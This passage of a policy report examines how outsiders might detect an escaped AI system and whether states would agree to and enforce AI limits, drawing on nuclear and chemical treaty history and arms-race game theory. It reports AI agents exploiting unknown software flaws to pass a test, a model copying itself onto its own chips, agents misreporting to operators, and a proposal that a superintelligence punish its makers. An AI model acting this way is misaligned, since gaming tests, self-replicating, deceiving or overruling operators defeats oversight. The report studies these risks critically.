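These remedies all depend on somebody noticing, and the companies themselves were slow to notice. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether outsiders could detect loss of control from open sources, which are evidence that anyone can lawfully collect. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cyber security and weapons monitoring, and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI system might leave.

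They give priority to three methods. Analysts can collect conversations that users post online and look for deception or refusal to follow instructions. They can study public records of internet addresses and security certificates for signs that a system is making unexpected connections or copying itself. They can compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does. The specialists considered it one of the best warning signs when an agent does far more than its task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. The attack on Hugging Face fits both descriptions, since hundreds of agents used previously unknown software flaws to try to pass a test.

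Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, before OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed these cases, so the incidents are a fair but limited test of the idea. Several left public traces. Mythos 5 put its package in an open repository, the German wiki was a public site, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote data to public pages on Hugging Face. Reuters exposed the wiki case before the company admitted it. But a public trace does not identify who is responsible. Hugging Face could see that it had an intruder, but did not know that the intruder was an AI company's test until OpenAI's staff exchanged information with it.

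In their view, the most reliable place to detect such an agent is at the few cloud companies that run the leading models. An agent that relies on one of these models has to contact the provider at every step of its reasoning, so unusual traffic might reveal it. This method would miss the copy in Japan, which has its own weights and runs them on its own 16 chips. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting signs of a system copying itself as hardly feasible from open sources, but highly feasible if regulators can see the cloud companies' private records.

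Even with those records, most alarms would be false. Suppose cloud companies have 100,000 customers with clusters of the right size, and one of those customers is an escaped model. A test that catches 99% of escaped models and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary customers would produce about 100 false alarms and probably one real one. Investigators could check a hundred accounts in a few days if they had the authority to ask who the customers were. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary customers, they would have to check about 5,000 accounts, and the model might move before they finished.

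Bollinger and colleagues present open-source work as a supplement to other monitoring and say it cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They would assign it to an international body that is independent of the AI developers and funded from outside the industry. An independent monitor might not have found the Medicare breach on the day it happened. But OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach before emailing the agency, and an independent monitor would have had no reason to wait.

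## Whether states would agree to limits and enforce them

An outside monitor that spots an escaped AI system can only warn others. If the system came from a project that broke an international limit, one government then has to confront another. States have broken weapons treaties often enough that past cases give a fair idea of how such confrontations turn out.

### Five breaches

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site worked on machines to enrich uranium. The inspectors missed this work until 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait and the UN Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere. The response was forceful, but it followed a war fought for another reason, so it is weak evidence of what governments will do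 about cheating alone. In 2003 American leaders made the opposite mistake and invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that it no longer had, although UN inspectors there had found no evidence of them.

Inspectors found signs that North Korea had understated its plutonium work, but the response failed to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 the country told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples from the plant suggested it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994, but after the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after refusing the inspection. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days after the test, and in 2024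 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Iran hid enrichment work from inspectors for about 18 years, until an exile group revealed the site at Natanz in 2002. Detection later worked quite well, and under the 2015 deal inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. But an agreement can fail even when the inspected party complies. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits openly a year later.

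In Syria, too, the detection of violations worked better than the response to them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete, and a joint UN and OPCW team concluded that the government had used sarin again in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of that team's mandate. The United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian military sites, and OPCW members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights.

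Both failed in the Soviet case. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected a weapons programme but had no right to inspect. Firm evidence came ten years later from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to some visits, but it never opened its military laboratories.

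Better instruments would have helped detect violations by Iraq and the Soviet Union, but they would have done little about North Korea or Syria, where the evidence was good and a permanent member of the Security Council protected the offender. Any AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, which refers violations to the Council, would face the same serious problem, because the United States and China lead in AI and both hold a veto there.

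### Iran's uranium and the last nuclear limits

Iran's case has since worsened. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, and can't establish how much there is now or where it is. The material was enriched to as much as 60%, so it held roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not checked this stock for seventeen months.

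They lost sight of it because Israel and the United States bombed the sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

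The four Western powers at the IAEA's November board meeting accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Iran clearly has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but its reluctance is understandable because attackers hit its nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. The attacks set back the known plants, but the agency also lost track of the uranium. A government tempted to sabotage a rival's AI project should expect a similar trade-off.

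New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no dialogue was under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, and Washington had replied that it wanted a better agreement that included China. China has long refused to join such talks while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

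Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint text, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball notes that their three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

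Washington and Moscow kept some limit on these weapons for most of five decades, including years of great hostility, so none of this shows that arms control is impossible. But an AI treaty proposed in late 2026 would be harder for these governments than the agreement they have just let lapse.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Two days after the Shenzhen declaration, states finished a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, had to decide what to do with the elements agreed in September. Support for a treaty was broad. Campaigners counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair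 proposes*).

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law is enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a treaty supporter's account, follows the text as it weakened:

- The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported.
- By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, the diplomatic mark for disputed wording. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
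- On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", and later versions mixed binding and non-binding provisions.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it binds anyone.

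The consensus rule explains most of this, because any member can block a decision by objecting. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the text would pass only about 28% of the time. In practice the objectors are predictable, because they are the states with the most to lose, and delay does them little harm. A majority that prefers a weak text to none will keep weakening it until the most reluctant state stops objecting. Human Rights Watch (2018) described the same pattern eight years earlier, when five states, among them Russia and the United States, strongly opposed a new treaty. The previous review conference, in 2021, also ended without a conclusive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

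The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the 2026 conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That claim is defensible, because the expert group may now write the instrument itself. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026), was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Still, three years of work changed only a few words of the mandate, and Russia or the United States can block the next step too.

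States can also act without consensus. OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds majority, and in 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let the organisation name those who use chemical weapons in Syria. States that wanted to ban landmines, and later cluster munitions, left the consensus forum and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Many countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could reasonably accept that outcome, since a ban among a hundred countries would create a norm and bind their armies. A limit on training the largest AI models would achieve very little without the United States and China, so leaving the consensus forum is a much worse option for states seeking one.

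### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The two governments have begun to talk about AI directly. After a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

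The November meeting produced less in writing. President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement of that agreement released after the talks. The declaration that both leaders agreed to with Putin has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, and does not mention AI.

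A dialogue and a channel have been announced, but the two governments have described the principle separately, and their descriptions don't quite match. Bessent's version concerns armies, so it would not cover a company's runaway research model. The Chinese wording is broad enough to cover such a model but sets no limit that anyone could check. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that sentence in their published accounts.

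For loss of control, the incident channel matters most, because a government could use it to warn of an escaped model without first agreeing to any limit. Its value will depend on what the two sides count as an incident and whether they answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary requested a call with his Chinese counterpart over an existing line, and Beijing declined.

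### A shared danger and a winner's prize

If Miotti is right that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, states should be more willing to cooperate on AI than they were on missiles. Sceptics reply that a permanent advantage for the winner would outweigh the shared danger.

A simple game with invented numbers helps test both arguments. Each of two states either keeps to a limit on AI development or races past it. If both keep to the limit, each gets 30 points. If one wins a race and controls the result, it gets 100 points and the other loses 50. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Any race may end in loss of control, in which case each state loses 1,000 points. If the leaders think the chance of that is 2%, the average results are as follows, with State A's first.

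| | State B keeps the limit | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps the limit | 30, 30 | −69, 78 |
| State A races | 78, −69 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 4.5, although both would prefer the 30 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual explanation of arms races, but the states would face a different game if their leaders' beliefs changed.

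| Leaders' beliefs | Both keep the limit | Race alone | Keep the limit alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk, limited prize | 30 | 78 | −69 | 4.5 | Race |
| 10% risk, limited prize | 30 | −10 | −145 | −77.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% risk, or 20% if both race, limited prize | 30 | −10 | −145 | −180 | Keep the limit |
| 10% risk, permanent prize | 30 | 800 | −1,000 | −100 | Race |

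In the last row, the winner gains 1,000 and the loser, dominated for good, loses 1,000.

The shared-danger argument is right about the second row. Once the risk is high enough, no sensible leader would break an agreement that the other side was keeping. Racing alone stops paying when

p > (W − R) / (W + D)

where p is the chance of losing control, W is the value of winning, R is the value of mutual restraint and D is the loss in a disaster. With the limited prize, a risk above about 6.4% is enough.

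But a rival that races anyway exposes both states to the disaster. If a second racer adds nothing to the danger, the other state may as well try to win. A leader in the second row should keep the limit only if she is at least 63% confident that the other side will. Verification is worthwhile here because it can supply that confidence. If a second, hurried project doubles the risk, as in the third row, a state should hold back even if its rival races. That assumption is plausible for two reckless projects, but less so for a careful developer racing a careless one.

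The sceptics are right about the last row. The risk is still 10%, but the prize restores the prisoner's dilemma, and the risk would have to exceed 48.5% before a state had no incentive to break mutual restraint. This result depends on how leaders weigh the disaster. If they valued human extinction at −10,000 instead of −1,000, a risk of about 9% would be enough even with a permanent prize. So the two camps disagree mostly about two numbers that nobody can measure, and a leader could rationally reach either conclusion.

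Neither government will leave the race unless both are convinced that the risk is serious. Suppose that, with the limited prize, Beijing puts the risk at 10% and Washington puts it at 2%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, does better by racing too. A scientific finding that raised one government's estimate would change nothing unless the other government also accepted it. This is a good argument for joint research on the risk and for sharing evidence about incidents, even when it is embarrassing.

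The table also leaves out time. Countries that deal with each other every year can punish cheating in the next round, and much of ordinary diplomacy works this way. If the winner's advantage is permanent, the other countries may have no later chance to punish cheating.

### Punishing the winner

States could try to remove the incentive to race in the last row by penalizing the winner. A state that races alone there does 770 points better than one that keeps the limit. Since it wins a controllable system only nine times in ten, the penalty would have to be at least about 856 points to cancel that gain. Sanctions on that scale are hard to imagine, and a state with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

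*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that a future superintelligence enforce agreements on AI. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks such an agreement ("defects", in game theory) should suffer more than they gained. The superintelligence would then carry out the punishment, or at least refuse to reward its makers. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery, and it would probably learn of the agreement from its training data. A government planning to cheat would therefore have to worry that the system it built would leave it worse off. If the system did not share those values, the paper argues, building it would be even more foolish.

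The proposal addresses a difficulty in the record above, because the punishment takes almost no resources and needs neither a Security Council vote nor an inspector who catches the cheating in time. But the penalty has to grow as the chance of enforcement shrinks. If a government thinks there is a one in ten chance that the system would act, the required penalty rises from 856 points to about 8,560.

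A cheating government would also try to reduce that chance, since it controls the training. Manheim calls a system loyal only to its makers untrustworthy, and so self-defeating to build. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because a government seeking dominance would want that kind of loyalty and might well think it had achieved it.

A system that overrules its operators to punish them is also a problem for anyone worried about loss of control, because the operators no longer control it. Manheim wants systems to punish only people who have broken a widely endorsed agreement, but a system trained to make that judgement could make it wrongly, or be deceived about who cheated first. Refusing to help a defector would be much safer than punishing one, and would still remove most of what the defector stood to gain.

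Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", and leaves companies and countries to settle the limits. Researchers could test part of the idea by giving a current model convincing evidence that its developer is breaking a public agreement and seeing whether the model keeps working.
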